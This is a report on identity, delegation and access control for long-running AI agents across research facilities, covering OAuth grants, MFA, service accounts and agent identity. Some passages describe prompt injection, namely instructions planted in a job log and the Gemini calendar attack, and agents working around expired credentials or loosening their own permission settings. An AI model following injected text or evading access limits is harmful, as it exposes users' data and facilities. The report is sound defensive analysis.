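# Authentication and scoped authority for long-running AI agents across research facilities

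## Research facilities, long-running agents and the terms of access control

An AI agent is software, now usually built on a language model, that chooses and takes actions on behalf of a person or another agent. Scientists have started to put such agents in charge of experiments. The agent operates an instrument or submits computing jobs, examines the results and chooses the next step. Access control is how an organisation decides who may use its equipment, computers and data, and within what limits. Research facilities (laboratories, instrument centres and computing centres that set their own rules for access) designed theirs for people who log in, work for some hours and log out. An agent can keep working for weeks, at several facilities at once. Staff at each facility need to know whose agent it is, what it may do there and how to stop it.

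Agents already work at real instruments for long stretches. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi et al., 2026) describes a team of agents at a Brookhaven National Laboratory beamline, a station where X-rays from an accelerator pass through a sample. One agent operated the instrument, one analysed the scattering patterns and one picked the next spot to measure. The team worked for more than 50 active hours over three sessions, while a single scientist gave high-level direction. At the Advanced Photon Source, the X-ray facility of Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, agents are moving from demonstrations into production, according to *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin et al., 2026).

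A campaign is a series of experiments and computations towards one research goal. A typical campaign in materials discovery may span more than ten facilities and take months of manual coordination, according to *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (Shin, Souza and colleagues, 2025). The paper's example cycles between synthesis at one site, measurement at a beamline and simulation on a supercomputer, with researchers managing the handovers. An agent that took over this work would need permission at each facility.

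### What a facility controls, and why it writes its own rules

The US Department of Energy (DOE) funds many of the largest American facilities. The DOE Office of Science defines a user facility as one open to all interested users, whatever their nationality or institution. Anyone may apply, and merit review decides who gets the resources. More than 38,000 researchers use these facilities each year, according to the office's *Office of Science User Facilities*. Each facility runs its own application process.

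To get beam time at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility, a researcher registers, receives a badge number for life and submits a proposal for review, according to the facility's *User Access Framework* (2025). Her home institution must also have a legal agreement with the contractor that runs Argonne, covering liability, intellectual property and money, even if she only mails in samples or operates the experiment remotely. Under the facility's *Experiment Safety Overview*, the team first declares on a form who will take part, what they will do and what the hazards are. On the day of the experiment, a floor coordinator gets a signature from the team's on-site spokesperson and checks hazards and training. The experiment cannot begin until the coordinator has posted the documents at the beamline.

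Computing centres allocate time in node-hours, one node-hour being an hour's use of one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) awards them to a project for use on a particular machine. Computing centres' rules deal more with data and misuse than with injury. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) confines use to the approved project, bans classified information and weapons design from its systems, refuses applicants from five countries that US export rules restrict, and reserves the right to monitor everything. It ties each account to one named person, who logs in with a one-time password. NERSC, the Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, disables the account of anyone who shares a password, under its *Account Policies*. ALCF's *Addendum to Argonne National Laboratory's Information Technology Access Agreement*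 (2026) prohibits group accounts and makes a project's leader responsible for overseeing every user on the project.

Facilities write their own access rules, even though a single national rulebook would be easier for everyone, mostly because they would bear the damage and the blame if something went wrong. A bad command at a beamline can ruin a sample that nobody can remake; Shin and colleagues list irreplaceable samples, expensive equipment and irreversible experiments among the constraints of laboratory science. A bad command at a computing centre can use up a project's whole award or put controlled data where the law forbids it. Du and colleagues apply the same thinking to agents. They argue that developers should never rely on the agent to respect physical limits, which belong in the firmware, the control library or the tool that the agent calls, and that a human operator must be able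 to override the agent at once. Even where one program coordinates work across many systems, they want each system that carries out the work to enforce its own local permissions.

ESnet (2023), the Department of Energy's research network, complained in a presentation that users had to establish accounts and identities at each site and that policies were inconsistent across facilities. Rules about agents also differ. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy prohibits unattended agents on its research computers, as well as agents that submit jobs independently or start sub-agents (further agents that each take on part of the task). Starting sub-agents is grounds for immediate termination of the agent. NERSC also does not want a model operating unsupervised, but it lets users direct coding agents and advises them on good tasks for sub-agents.

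### Two attempts at crossing between sites

Kamatar, Pauloski and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Scientific Workflows with Federated Agents*, ran a computer search for metal-organic frameworks, materials made of metal clusters and organic linkers that can capture carbon dioxide. An AI model proposed linkers. Other software joined them to metal clusters, simulated whether each structure held together, refined the promising ones and estimated how much carbon dioxide they would take up. The results were then used to train the model further. Six agents divided the work. The Assembler, Database and Estimator ran on Chameleon Cloud, a computing testbed for researchers; the Generator and Validator ran on the supercomputer Aurora; and the Optimizer ran on another supercomputer, Polaris. The Validator ran on Aurora because one node there could validate 10.73 candidates a minute, against 4.34 on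 Polaris. The Optimizer ran on Polaris because the team could not build the optimisation software on Aurora.

The Optimizer's work lasted longer than its permission to use the supercomputer. It ran in batch jobs, which wait in a queue for their turn and were limited to 60 minutes each. When a job reached the limit, it ended along with any tasks still running inside it. The agent then submitted another job, where the interrupted tasks started again. A credential with an end date creates much the same situation, because the agent continues after its access lapses and a person or a program has to renew it.

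The run used three machines, but it is limited evidence about access across institutions. Aurora and Polaris both belong to ALCF, so the agents crossed only one institutional boundary, and every task was a computation. Kamatar and colleagues also built the agents' logic by hand, because when they let language models pick simulations and settings, they got misconfigured codes that ran without errors and gave wrong results. That was in 2025, and the Brookhaven experiments suggest that this objection to letting language models make such choices is quickly becoming outdated. The run did use a real access system. Academy, the software behind it, can give each agent its own identity and a token that the user can withdraw.

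*AI Agents for Enabling Autonomous Experiments* (2025), from Oak Ridge, describes a design that comes closer to a laboratory setting. Its agents steer additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in near real time with help from a supercomputer. But the manufacturing side of the test was simulated, and both facilities belong to the same national laboratory, so the test could not include a printer fault or a refusal by a second institution.

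### An invented campaign

Neither project covers the harder case, in which an agent decides how to use physical equipment at one institution and computing at another. The example from here on is therefore an invented campaign. A university scientist launches an agent, called the campaign agent, to search for a new material for 30 days. It directs work at three facilities, each with its own access rules, and has one sub-agent at each site.

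| Facility (invented) | Work there | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A, a robotic laboratory | 400 syntheses | about 13 a day |
| B, an X-ray beamline | 48 hours of measurement | about 7 minutes per sample, if all 400 go through |
| C, a supercomputer centre | 1,500 jobs using 20,000 node-hours | 50 jobs a day, about 13 node-hours each |

Fifty jobs a day is about one every 29 minutes, day and night, and no scientist can stay available to approve each one by hand for a month. At Facility B, by contrast, the sub-agent measures for only 48 of the campaign's 720 hours. Permission to move the instrument during the other 672 hours would add risk without any benefit.

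### Authentication, authorisation and audit

Suppose a request for a 40-node job reaches facility C at three in the morning on day 19. The sender is a principal, meaning a person, agent or program that an access system can identify and grant permissions to. Authentication is checking that the principal is who or what it claims to be, in this case the campaign's own sub-agent. Authorisation is then deciding what it may do, in this case whether a 40-node job fits the project's award on this machine this month. The centre needs both checks because a genuine sub-agent can ask for something it has no right to, and a thief with a stolen credential can ask for something the rules allow.

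South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, make the same distinction and add auditability, meaning that all parties can inspect the claims and credentials involved and verify that nobody has altered them. If the job fills a shared disk, facility staff also need to find out who did what, for whom, when and under which grant of permission. An audit record is a protected log entry containing those facts. Du and colleagues recommend logging every tool call an agent makes, with its arguments and result. They also warn against letting an agent's plan, or its memory of an earlier approval, substitute for the authorisation record.

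An agent that logs in with a scientist's account acts as her, and the facility's systems register one principal, the scientist. NERSC describes coding agents as having the same permissions as the user. *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, the rules of Purdue University's research computing centre (RCAC), holds the user responsible for everything the agent does, "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". This makes clear who is responsible and requires no new systems. But it also gives the agent all of the scientist's access, logs both under the same account name, and leaves staff unable to disable the agent's login without disabling hers.

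An agent that acts *for* the scientist presents its own identity and proof that she authorised it. South and colleagues want the service it contacts to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts on behalf of a specific person, and that it has permission for the specific actions. This is delegation, in which one principal grants another some of its authority while both stay identifiable. The scientist may well carry the same responsibility either way, but facility C can now give the sub-agent less access than it gives her, and can revoke the sub-agent's access without revoking hers.

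### One OAuth 2.0 grant, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is an internet standard commonly used to let a program act for a person on the web. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with the earlier practice of giving the program the person's password. The program has to store the password and gets far more access than it needs. The owner cannot cut off one program without changing the password for all of them, and a break-in at any one exposes everything the password protects. OAuth replaces the password with a token, a string that stands for a limited permission.

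The standard has four roles. In the invented campaign the scientist is the resource owner, who grants access, and the agent's software is the client, which asks for it. Facility C runs the authorisation server, which issues tokens, and the resource server, here its job-submission service. "Owner" is a stretch, since the supercomputer is not hers; she can pass on only what her project's award allows her. Somebody has already registered the agent's software with the authorisation server and set up a secret or key with which it can prove itself. The most familiar form of the grant then goes like this:

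1. The agent's software sends the scientist's browser to C's authorisation server, with the scope it wants. Scope means the stated limits of a grant: which actions, on which resources, how much and until when. In OAuth itself a scope is just a list of text strings, perhaps "submit-jobs", and the authorisation server defines what they mean.
2. The scientist logs in there. The standard leaves the method open; at C she types a password and a one-time code. The agent receives neither.
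3. The server shows her what the agent is asking for, and she consents.
4. The server sends her browser back to the agent's software with an authorisation code, which is good for one exchange.
5. The software proves its own identity to the authorisation server and hands over the code. It gets back an access token, a short-lived credential that a program presents with each request. If the server's policy allows, it also gets a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens without a fresh login.
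6. The agent sends its job to the job-submission service along with the access token. The service checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and accepts the job.
7. Once the access token has expired, the service rejects it. The software takes the refresh token to the authorisation server and comes away with a new access token, of the same scope or a narrower one.

The refresh token never goes to the job-submission service, so a leak there exposes only an access token that expires soon. If C's access tokens last an hour (an invented figure), the campaign will use 720 of them from a single login. On day 30, the agent will still be relying on the scientist's consent from day 1 to submit jobs she has never heard of.

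All of this covers one facility. Hardt leaves the interaction between the authorisation server and the resource server outside the standard, and expects the standard alone to produce many implementations that do not work together. Facilities A and B would each have to issue their own grant. The scientist would also need a separate account at each facility, unless the two have set up federation, in which one organisation accepts identities that another vouches for.

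## Check where a facility's present access system fails an agent

The OAuth grant at facility C needs one piece of software to issue tokens and another to accept them. Many real facilities offer outsiders neither. According to *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), the only way into a supercomputer at most national laboratories is SSH, an encrypted connection to a command line, usually through a gateway machine and with a second proof of identity. A designer therefore has to check what each facility has, and the quickest way is to try running a small, harmless job from an ordinary user account, the way the agent would.

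The check starts with the facility's written rules, before any test. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* bans unattended agents, and the ban covers resubmitting jobs based on earlier results, which the invented campaign would do every day. ALCF's *AI Guidance* allows agents but offers no support for them. LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, also allows agents, but its *AI agent guide* forbids users from giving a password or SSH key to an agent on a third party's system, such as a cloud service, because it counts this as credential sharing. An agent on the user's own workstation may use the keys stored there. An agent that has to run for 30 days is more likely to run in a cloud service than on a laptop, so this restriction could determine the design.

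### Logging in and staying logged in

Most of these logins require something that only a person has. NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)* requires a password followed by a six-digit code that an app generates, changes every 30 seconds and accepts only once. ALCF's *User Authentication Policy* requires a one-time passcode on every production system. The code shows that someone holding the device is present at login. A user could copy the secret that generates the codes onto the agent's machine, but it would then be stored alongside the password, and anyone who broke into the machine would get both.

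At CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, users approve new SSH connections on their phones, which an agent can't do. MIT CSAIL's *Agentic Coding Best Practices* warns that an agent will usually treat the failed connection as a temporary fault and try again. After repeated failures, CSAIL's security software blocks the IP address of the machine the agent is running on. The first block lasts two minutes and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before, so the tenth would last about 17 hours. The block also locks out everyone else who shares the address, which can mean a whole office. CSAIL recommends that the researcher open a connection by hand and let the agent's later connections run through it. With the recommended settings, that connection closes after 30 minutes without use, and it breaks if the researcher moves her laptop to another network.

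A designer can test for this by trying to connect once from a machine with no open connection, then noting what the facility requires and who could supply it.

An agent needs to keep its access for the whole campaign. An SSH key from NERSC lasts 24 hours by default, and when it expires the user gets a password prompt with no explanation. MIT CSAIL has the same problem with Kerberos tickets, which are time-limited credentials that an institution's login server issues. An agent whose ticket expires mid-task sees what looks like a failed login and starts retrying. CSAIL also warns against letting an agent work around the problem by writing a script that reads the user's password from a file. The test is to leave a harmless task running past the expiry time and record the exact error, because the agent's software will have to recognise that error and stop.

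Some facilities do offer a programming interface with tokens, and there the designer should look for the credential that a person has to renew. NERSC's *Authentication* describes one where a user registers a "client", a key pair with which her software obtains access tokens. The tokens last about ten minutes, but the software can replace them by itself, so they do an unattended agent no harm. The client is the obstacle. The more it can do, the sooner it expires:

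| What the client can do | Lifetime |
|---|---|
| Low-risk requests only | 60 days |
| Submit jobs or run any command | 2 days |
| The same, after NERSC has reviewed the workflow's security | 30 days |

A client that can submit jobs also works from only two ranges of network addresses, so an agent that moves between cloud machines could lose access on its first day even though its key is still valid.

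### What happened when researchers put agents in front of scientific services

*Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025) describes several of these problems occurring together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server offers a set of tools, such as "transfer this file", with a description of each, and the agent chooses among them. Pan, Chard and colleagues wrote MCP servers for services that scientists already used, including status pages from ALCF and NERSC, and Globus, which moves research data and runs functions on remote computers.

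The agents could do research across institutions. One agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, studied the evolution of bacterial motor proteins. It fetched and aligned the protein sequences on Polaris at ALCF, copied the result to Perlmutter at NERSC, and ran the most compute-intensive part of the analysis there. The researchers had configured access at both sites beforehand and put the details in the prompt.

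Authentication was harder. Running the MCP servers as a central hosted service would have meant passing users' tokens to it safely, refreshing them, keeping sessions alive and requesting wider scopes as tasks required. The team avoided this by running the servers locally, in the user's own trusted environment, with software that handled logins and acquired further scopes when needed.

That is a sensible answer for a scientist sitting at her computer. But a month-long campaign then depends on her machine staying on, and the agent's permissions can grow during that time. Pan and colleagues list hosting such services across institutions, under present authentication models, as an open challenge. They also describe MCP's authentication scheme as changing rapidly, so the details from August 2025 are probably more out of date than the general problem.

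Their agents were good at recovering from errors. One read the message from a failed function, saw that its request was malformed and sent a corrected one. Others resubmitted file transfers with the right path. The same persistence gets an agent's machine blocked at CSAIL. The agent's software should treat "wrong path" and "not logged in" as different kinds of failure, and call a person when the agent is not logged in.

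### Everything the user can reach

Inherited access is the easiest mismatch to overlook because it produces no error message. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks the account the program runs under and the groups that account belongs to. According to *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an agent running under its user's account inherits Kerberos tickets, SSH keys, the right to submit jobs, and access to the files of every project the user belongs to.

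In *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, Li (2026) gives the example of a user who belongs to projects A and B and asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. If somebody has planted instructions in the job's log and the agent follows them (an attack called prompt injection), it may read project B's files or launch an unrelated job. The operating system and the scheduler, which queues jobs and assigns them to nodes, then record permitted activity by a legitimate user. The paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed, but facility staff can easily check whether an agent inherits the user's access. From the agent's session, they can try to list a directory that belongs to a project unrelated to the agent's task, then submit a one-minute job charged to that project's award. If both work, the agent has more authority than its task needs.

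Facilities have some partial remedies. NERSC recommends a mode in which a coding agent can write only inside its working directory, but the agent can still read everything its user can. *AI Coding Agents*, from the University of Southern California's research computing centre (USC CARC), describes centrally installed rules that deny some actions, such as reading a user's private SSH keys, and make the agent ask before others. The centre sets these rules in the configuration of Claude Code and Codex, so they would not apply to a different agent program under the same account.

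According to OLCF's *Get a Token*, each token for Oak Ridge's programming interface covers a single project, and a job submitted with it runs under that project's automation account instead of the user's. Access to a whole project may still be far more than one task needs. OLCF's *Overview* holds the person who generated the token responsible for its use, and describes the service as an early release that nobody should rely on for production work.

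### Long jobs behind short requests

A web service normally answers a request within seconds, but a supercomputer job can wait in a queue for hours before it starts. The agent therefore receives only a job number at first and has to come back for the result. If the service holds the connection open until the work is finished, the request may time out, and an agent that assumes failure may submit the job again and be charged for both runs. Checking too often is also a problem, and LUMI lists aggressive querying of the job scheduler among the ways agents disturb a shared machine.

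Credentials make this worse because a job can outlast the permission that started it. A six-hour job at NERSC would span the lifetimes of about 36 access tokens. This is harmless while the client is valid, but if the client's two-day validity ends during the job, the job can finish with no agent able to collect the results. At CSAIL, by contrast, the tokens for one of the laboratory's file systems never reach batch jobs, so a job starts normally and then can't find its files.

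A useful test is to submit a job that will outlast the credential, then disconnect and log in again. The designer should then be able to find the job, cancel it or collect its output, and confirm that only one copy ran. Some hangs are unrelated to access. For example, ALCF limits how many processes and threads each user can run on a login node, and an agent that reaches the limit stalls or fails to launch programs.

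### One name in the log, and a separate log at each facility

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific workflows on which agents run under the user's account. By design, the scheduler and audit trail treat a job submitted by an agent as the user's own. A designer can test any facility for the same effect in ten minutes by submitting one job by hand and one through the agent, then asking the facility's staff to tell them apart from their own records. The designer can then ask the staff to stop the agent without locking out the scientist.

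Each facility keeps its own log, and nobody holds them all. Li describes a leak in which one agent writes a file, a second reads protected data and a third sends text to an approved AI model. Each step looks ordinary in its own agent's log. A campaign can also fail with no attacker involved. Staff at one site may suspend the agent because of bad samples while the other two sites go on measuring and simulating them. Staff can check for this in a rehearsal by withdrawing access at one facility, timing how long the others carry on, and recording whether anyone there hears about it.

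In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (July 2026), Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and many colleagues put these problems near the centre of a two-year plan for automated science. They call identity and delegated authorisation at facility scale the "most-cited blocker" for agent interfaces, because agents must act for a scientist across institutions without holding broad, long-lived credentials. They also note that request-and-response tools are poorly suited to long jobs, and that questions of liability and intellectual property arise as soon as an agent at one institution drives an instrument at another.

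The roadmap gives no count to support "most-cited", so the claim is best read as the judgement of experienced builders. Its only citation for the claim is the paper by Pan and colleagues, which shares two authors with the roadmap, Kyle Chard and Ian Foster. The facilities' own user guides are better evidence because they describe the same failures and their writers had no stake in the roadmap.

The roadmap scores its milestones, and calls the scores provisional. Two of them bear on access:

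- M11 is coordination between agents in under a second on a zero-trust basis, meaning that every request has to prove itself wherever on the network it comes from. The roadmap rates it open.
- M18 is agent identity and governance across institutions. It is new in this edition.

Both are targets for the second year of the plan, which is dated July 2026, so they are due roughly by mid-2028. Anyone launching a campaign before then will have to work with the access systems the facilities have now. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also find that the goals most closely tied to model capability have advanced fastest, while those that require institutions to build something together mostly remain open. Better models alone are therefore unlikely to close this gap.

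### What ordinary scripts already suffered

Much of this predates AI agents. NERSC acknowledged in its *NUG MFA Presentation* (2018) that entering a one-time code for every connection "isn't very friendly with scripts/workflows". It introduced the 24-hour key to address this, so users can log in once a day instead. NERSC projects can also have a shared account, similar to the service accounts that companies give to unattended programs. However, according to NERSC's *Collaboration Accounts*, a named person must still enter their own password and one-time code to get a key for the shared account.

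The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, the country's national computing service, describes special machines that unattended scripts can use without a second factor in *Automation in the context of multifactor authentication*. A researcher first tells support staff which commands her automation will run. Her SSH key then works only from a declared range of network addresses, can't open an interactive session, and runs only a command or group of commands specified in advance, such as file transfers.

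This suits a script that copies files every night but not an agent, which the researcher is using so that it can decide what to run next. She could ask for the group of job-scheduling commands, but a key that allows batch jobs lets its holder run almost any program inside them.

Expiring logins, inherited permissions, long queues and shared names in the log all caused trouble for unattended scripts. With agents, there is the added risk that someone else's text can change what they do. They may also improvise when access fails, whereas a script stops or retries as its author wrote it, and they can hand work to other agents. Shared names in the log also matter more. If a script misbehaves, its author can read the code and work out what it did. Agent behaviour is harder to reconstruct afterwards, as the University of Arizona notes in its policy, so investigators depend more on the log. *Towards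 Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026), which examined how people use agents on computing clusters, states that "Agents are not simply humans operating faster" and argues that facilities should treat agents as principals in their own right.

Some builders have decided that agents need no new access system. On PegasusAI Studio, an agent has no privilege that its user lacks, and in one live test a workflow completed all 31 computing steps on nodes the user had obtained at another centre. *ASCEND* (2026) describes a single-user system that runs on the researcher's side and needs no software at the facility. This approach is attractive because the facility's limits on the user also apply to the agent. It is probably enough for one person watching one agent on one cluster.

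It is not enough for the invented campaign. Under "no privilege that the user lacks", an agent could still have every privilege its user has, which is a lot for a scientist with several projects. She also can't watch the agent for 30 days, and if it runs on a cloud service, a rule like LUMI's would forbid her to give it her key. The objection is partly right, because renewal tools, restricted keys and project accounts already exist and a designer should reuse them. But none of them lets a facility recognise one agent and limit it to one task.

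### The survey applied to the invented campaign

Suppose a designer carries out the survey at the three facilities. All the findings here are invented, though C's two-day limit copies NERSC's.

| Check | A, robotic laboratory | B, X-ray beamline | C, supercomputer centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Password only; the agent gets in, but has to hold her password | Approval by phone; the agent fails | One-time code; the scientist logs in and consents |
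| Length of one login | 12 hours | One 8-hour shift | 2 days |
| Logins needed | 60 | 6 | 15 |
| Access beyond the campaign | Her whole group's recipes | Every motor on the beamline | Three other projects |
| Long tasks | Request times out before a synthesis ends | Measurement ends before the request times out | Job number at once; the agent must ask for the result |
| Name in the log | The scientist | The scientist | The scientist |
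| News of trouble at the other sites | None | None | None |

The scientist would have to log in 81 times in 30 days. The six logins at B are tolerable because somebody can be there at the start of each shift, and it may be wise to keep them because the equipment there can ruin a sample. The 60 logins at A are too many, because if she misses one in the evening, the robot can stand idle until morning and the campaign loses six or seven syntheses. A's timeouts are more urgent to fix, since an agent that repeats a request after a timeout may make the same sample twice.

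Suppose that on day 12 a furnace at A drifts out of calibration and A's staff suspend the agent there. Nobody has to tell C, where the sub-agent can keep using about 670 node-hours a day on materials that A never made properly. Even if A's staff called, they could give C only the scientist's name. C's staff would then have to search for the campaign's jobs among everything else she runs, or disable her account and stop her three other projects too.

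## Decide whose identity the agent uses

Staff at C cannot identify the campaign's jobs because the agent has no identity of its own there. Designers can choose from three options for the agent's identity. The agent can run under the user's account. It can use a service account, which belongs to a program or project instead of a person and which several programs often share. Or it can have its own identity, with a named person who is responsible for it.

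### The trouble with a shared account

A service account keeps working when the scientist's own login expires or she changes jobs, which is useful for a long campaign. But if three agents share one account, the log records them all under one name, and staff can't stop one agent without stopping all three. Facilities already forbid people to share accounts for much the same reason. UAF-RCS, the research computing service at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, bans sharing so that each user is solely responsible for what happens in her account. Companies seem to be less strict. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys (in effect, passwords for programs) and only 21.9% treated agents as principals in their own right.

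A service account avoids these problems if only one agent uses it and it has a named owner. This gives the agent its own identity, and may be the easiest way to do so at a facility that already has service accounts.

### The case for running as the user

Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, make the most detailed case for running agents as the user. Their platform, Studio, combines coding agents with Pegasus, which plans scientific workflows, and HTCondor, which schedules the jobs. The user's identity passes from her university login to the agent's jobs like this:

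1. The user signs in through CILogon, a service that lets researchers use their home institution's login elsewhere.
2. Authentik, an identity broker, passes her identity to JupyterHub, which starts a separate container (an isolated environment for running software) for each user.
3. Before the container starts, JupyterHub creates a home directory for her if she has none. It also issues a new HTCondor token in her name and puts it there.
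4. JupyterHub attaches the directory to her container.
5. Every process in the container, including every agent, runs under her user ID and uses her token. When an agent submits a job, HTCondor records it as hers.

A facility can therefore judge the agent's jobs by the rules it already applies to people. Thareja and colleagues did not have to change Pegasus or HTCondor. Many facilities' rules already fit this arrangement. CHTC, the high-throughput computing centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, warns users that "The agent did it" is no excuse. Harvard FASRC's *AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters* makes account holders responsible for what their agents do, because the agents run with the account holder's privileges.

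The arrangement also works in practice, at least when a person is available. In one test, a workflow that reconstructs the Event Horizon Telescope's image of a black hole failed twice because some of its software images were missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt them and resubmitted the workflow. All 55 jobs then finished less than an hour after the first failure, and each carried the user's identity. But so far, Studio's users have mainly been its developers and collaborators who already knew Pegasus.

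### The case for a separate identity

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) argues that agents should stop impersonating users. The paper, published by the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, proposes an access token with two identity fields. The `sub` (subject) field identifies the user who delegated the authority, and the `act` (actor) field identifies the agent using it. The service that receives the token can then log both names and set limits for the agent alone.

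The paper's closest parallel to a research campaign is an agent that sets up a new employee over days or weeks, ordering hardware, creating accounts and enrolling the person in benefits. Tokens tied to a user's session expire long before that work is finished. South therefore wants the agent to have a lasting identity that lets it log in by itself. However, a thief who stole that identity could use it in several systems for a long time.

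### How each side answers the other

Both sides promise attribution but define it differently. For Thareja and colleagues, a facility needs to trace every action to a user who is accountable for it. South also wants the facility to know whether the user or the agent acted. The user's name is enough for staff to know whom to call, but not to work out what went wrong. As Li points out, a scheduler's record looks the same whether the user asked for an action or the agent picked it up from malicious text in a log file.

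Studio partly addresses this by keeping its own records of what agents do. But it stores prompts and tool-call details only for users who opt in, and those records stay on the platform. When a user borrows nodes from another computing centre, that centre sees only her account. A separate identity shows that the agent acted, but not whose instructions it was following. Otsuka and colleagues note that an agent hijacked by prompt injection still passes every credential check.

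Least privilege, the principle that a user or program should have only the permissions its task needs, supports arguments for both options. Running the agent under the scientist's identity guarantees that it never has more access than she does. With a separate account, a careless administrator could give the agent more access than she has, or leave the account active after she loses her access. But her own access is much broader than the task needs, and Li and colleagues note that nothing keeps checking whether the agent's actions still serve that task.

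Studio limits what the agent can do on its own by requiring approvals. The agent may edit files in the user's workflow and data directories, but it must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory or submitting any workflow. The home directory rule exists partly because the agent's permission settings are stored there, so an unapproved write could loosen them. The whole approach has this weakness because the controls sit inside an account the agent can use. A facility that recognises the agent as a separate principal can enforce limits from outside the user's account.

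The approvals would also slow the invented campaign, although one approval can cover many jobs. On Studio, a gravitational-wave analysis ran 350 jobs from a single submission. At that size, five approvals would cover the campaign's 1,500 jobs. But the agent picks its simulations in response to new measurements, so it can't submit them in five large batches. Even one batch a day would require 30 approvals, including on weekends. Thareja and colleagues want evidence of reliability before they let agents submit workflows unattended.

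Running as the user is clearly easier to adopt. Facilities' procedures assume that an account holder is a person. ALCF (2026), for example, requires project leaders to approve and renew user accounts, including the approvals for foreign nationals, and it is unclear what nationality an agent would have. South acknowledges that existing login standards work well within one organisation when the user is present, but may fall short for autonomous work across several. Agent identity systems from different companies are also largely incompatible. Some research software is ahead of the facilities. Academy, which ran the search for carbon-capture materials, can already register each agent separately.

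Using the user's identity may be enough for a supervised agent at one facility, but the hypothetical campaign needs a separate identity for its agent because staff at three facilities must be able to refer to the same agent. If a facility refuses to register software, the agent can at least put its identifier in the name of every job it submits there. Anyone could forge that label, but it would help staff find the campaign's jobs quickly.

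### What stays the same when the agent changes

Over 30 days, the provider may replace the model, the scientist may edit the instructions or add a tool, the agent's memory will grow, and the software may move to another machine. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) asks whether an agent has moved or died when someone replaces its model, and whether two processes with copies of the same memory are both the original. It argues that the lasting agent consists of its identity, memory and code, and that the model, the software that runs it and the host machine are replaceable.

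That may suit the agent's owner, but the operators of a robotic laboratory have reason to object, because the model largely decides what the robot does next. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) separates two meanings of identity, which are whether the agent still behaves as described and whether two runs belong to the same security principal. An access system has to establish that the principal is the same, and a new model can change the agent's behaviour without changing the principal.

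*SoulAuth* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) builds an identity system around this separation. Each long-lived agent gets a permanent actor record. Its keys, login sessions and client software refer to that record, and any of them can change without creating a new actor. For every change, the designer has to decide whether this is still the same actor, whether an earlier login is still valid, and which actor past actions belong to. If an administrator revokes a key, for example, the actor and its history stay the same, but sessions that began with that key may have to end. Nobody may reuse a retired actor's identifier, because old log entries would then point to the wrong agent.

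The campaign agent needs such a record because it has to log in repeatedly for a month and people may later want to know what it did. A process that handles one request can do without one and rely on the identity of the application that started it.

SoulAuth is better as a design to copy than as a product to install today. Version 0.1.0 passed 61 checks of whether the software follows its design, but nine others remain unsatisfied. One of the gaps is that some past events still refer to an ID designed for human users instead of the actor record, which is a serious fault in a system meant to preserve attribution. Wang and colleagues also say that the record doesn't show whether an agent still behaves the same way. *Governable Individuals* (2026) makes the same criticism of bare identifiers in general, which stay the same whatever changes because they certify nothing about what they name.

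### Identities for running software

SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, offers some of the missing evidence. SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* sets out its three parts: a format for names, a signed document that proves a name, and an interface through which a program gets its document. SPIRE, the software that usually issues these documents, checks both the machine and the program before it signs one, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*. For example, it might check which user ID the program runs under and compute a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) of its container image, then compare both with conditions that an administrator registered in advance. These checks prevent another program on the same machine from getting the agent's document just by asking for it.

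The documents are short-lived and SPIRE replaces them automatically, so there is no permanent password to steal. They can be certificates or tokens, but SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible because an attacker who intercepts a token can reuse it.

But SPIRE verifies the container, and an agent's behaviour may depend on things outside it. In Studio, administrators can update the agents' instructions inside a running container without rebuilding its image. Studio's public version also gives every agent a single model name, and a gateway routes requests for that name to one of several open-weight models, or to a commercial model if they all fail. The instructions and the model could therefore both change while the image's hash stayed the same.

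SPIRE also depends on controlling the machines it checks, and South argues that this does not carry over to organisations that can't see those machines. Facility C could verify the signature on a document from the university, but it would have to trust that the university had set up sensible checks.

Wang and colleagues treat the two kinds of identity as compatible, and a designer can use both. SPIFFE identifies the program that is running now, and the actor record connects it to the agent that was running last week.

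### The argument for a fresh identity per task

*From Persistent to Ephemeral*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, argues that an agent should get a new identity for each task, covering only that task and expiring with it, instead of a lasting one. The main risk it describes is memory. Researchers at Tel Aviv University hid instructions in a calendar event, which Google's Gemini read when the user asked for a summary of the day. Days later the user said "thank you", and Gemini followed the hidden instructions and switched on smart-home devices. Such instructions can do less if the agent's permissions expire after each task. The post's sample policy ties an identity to a particular user, model and provider for 30 minutes.

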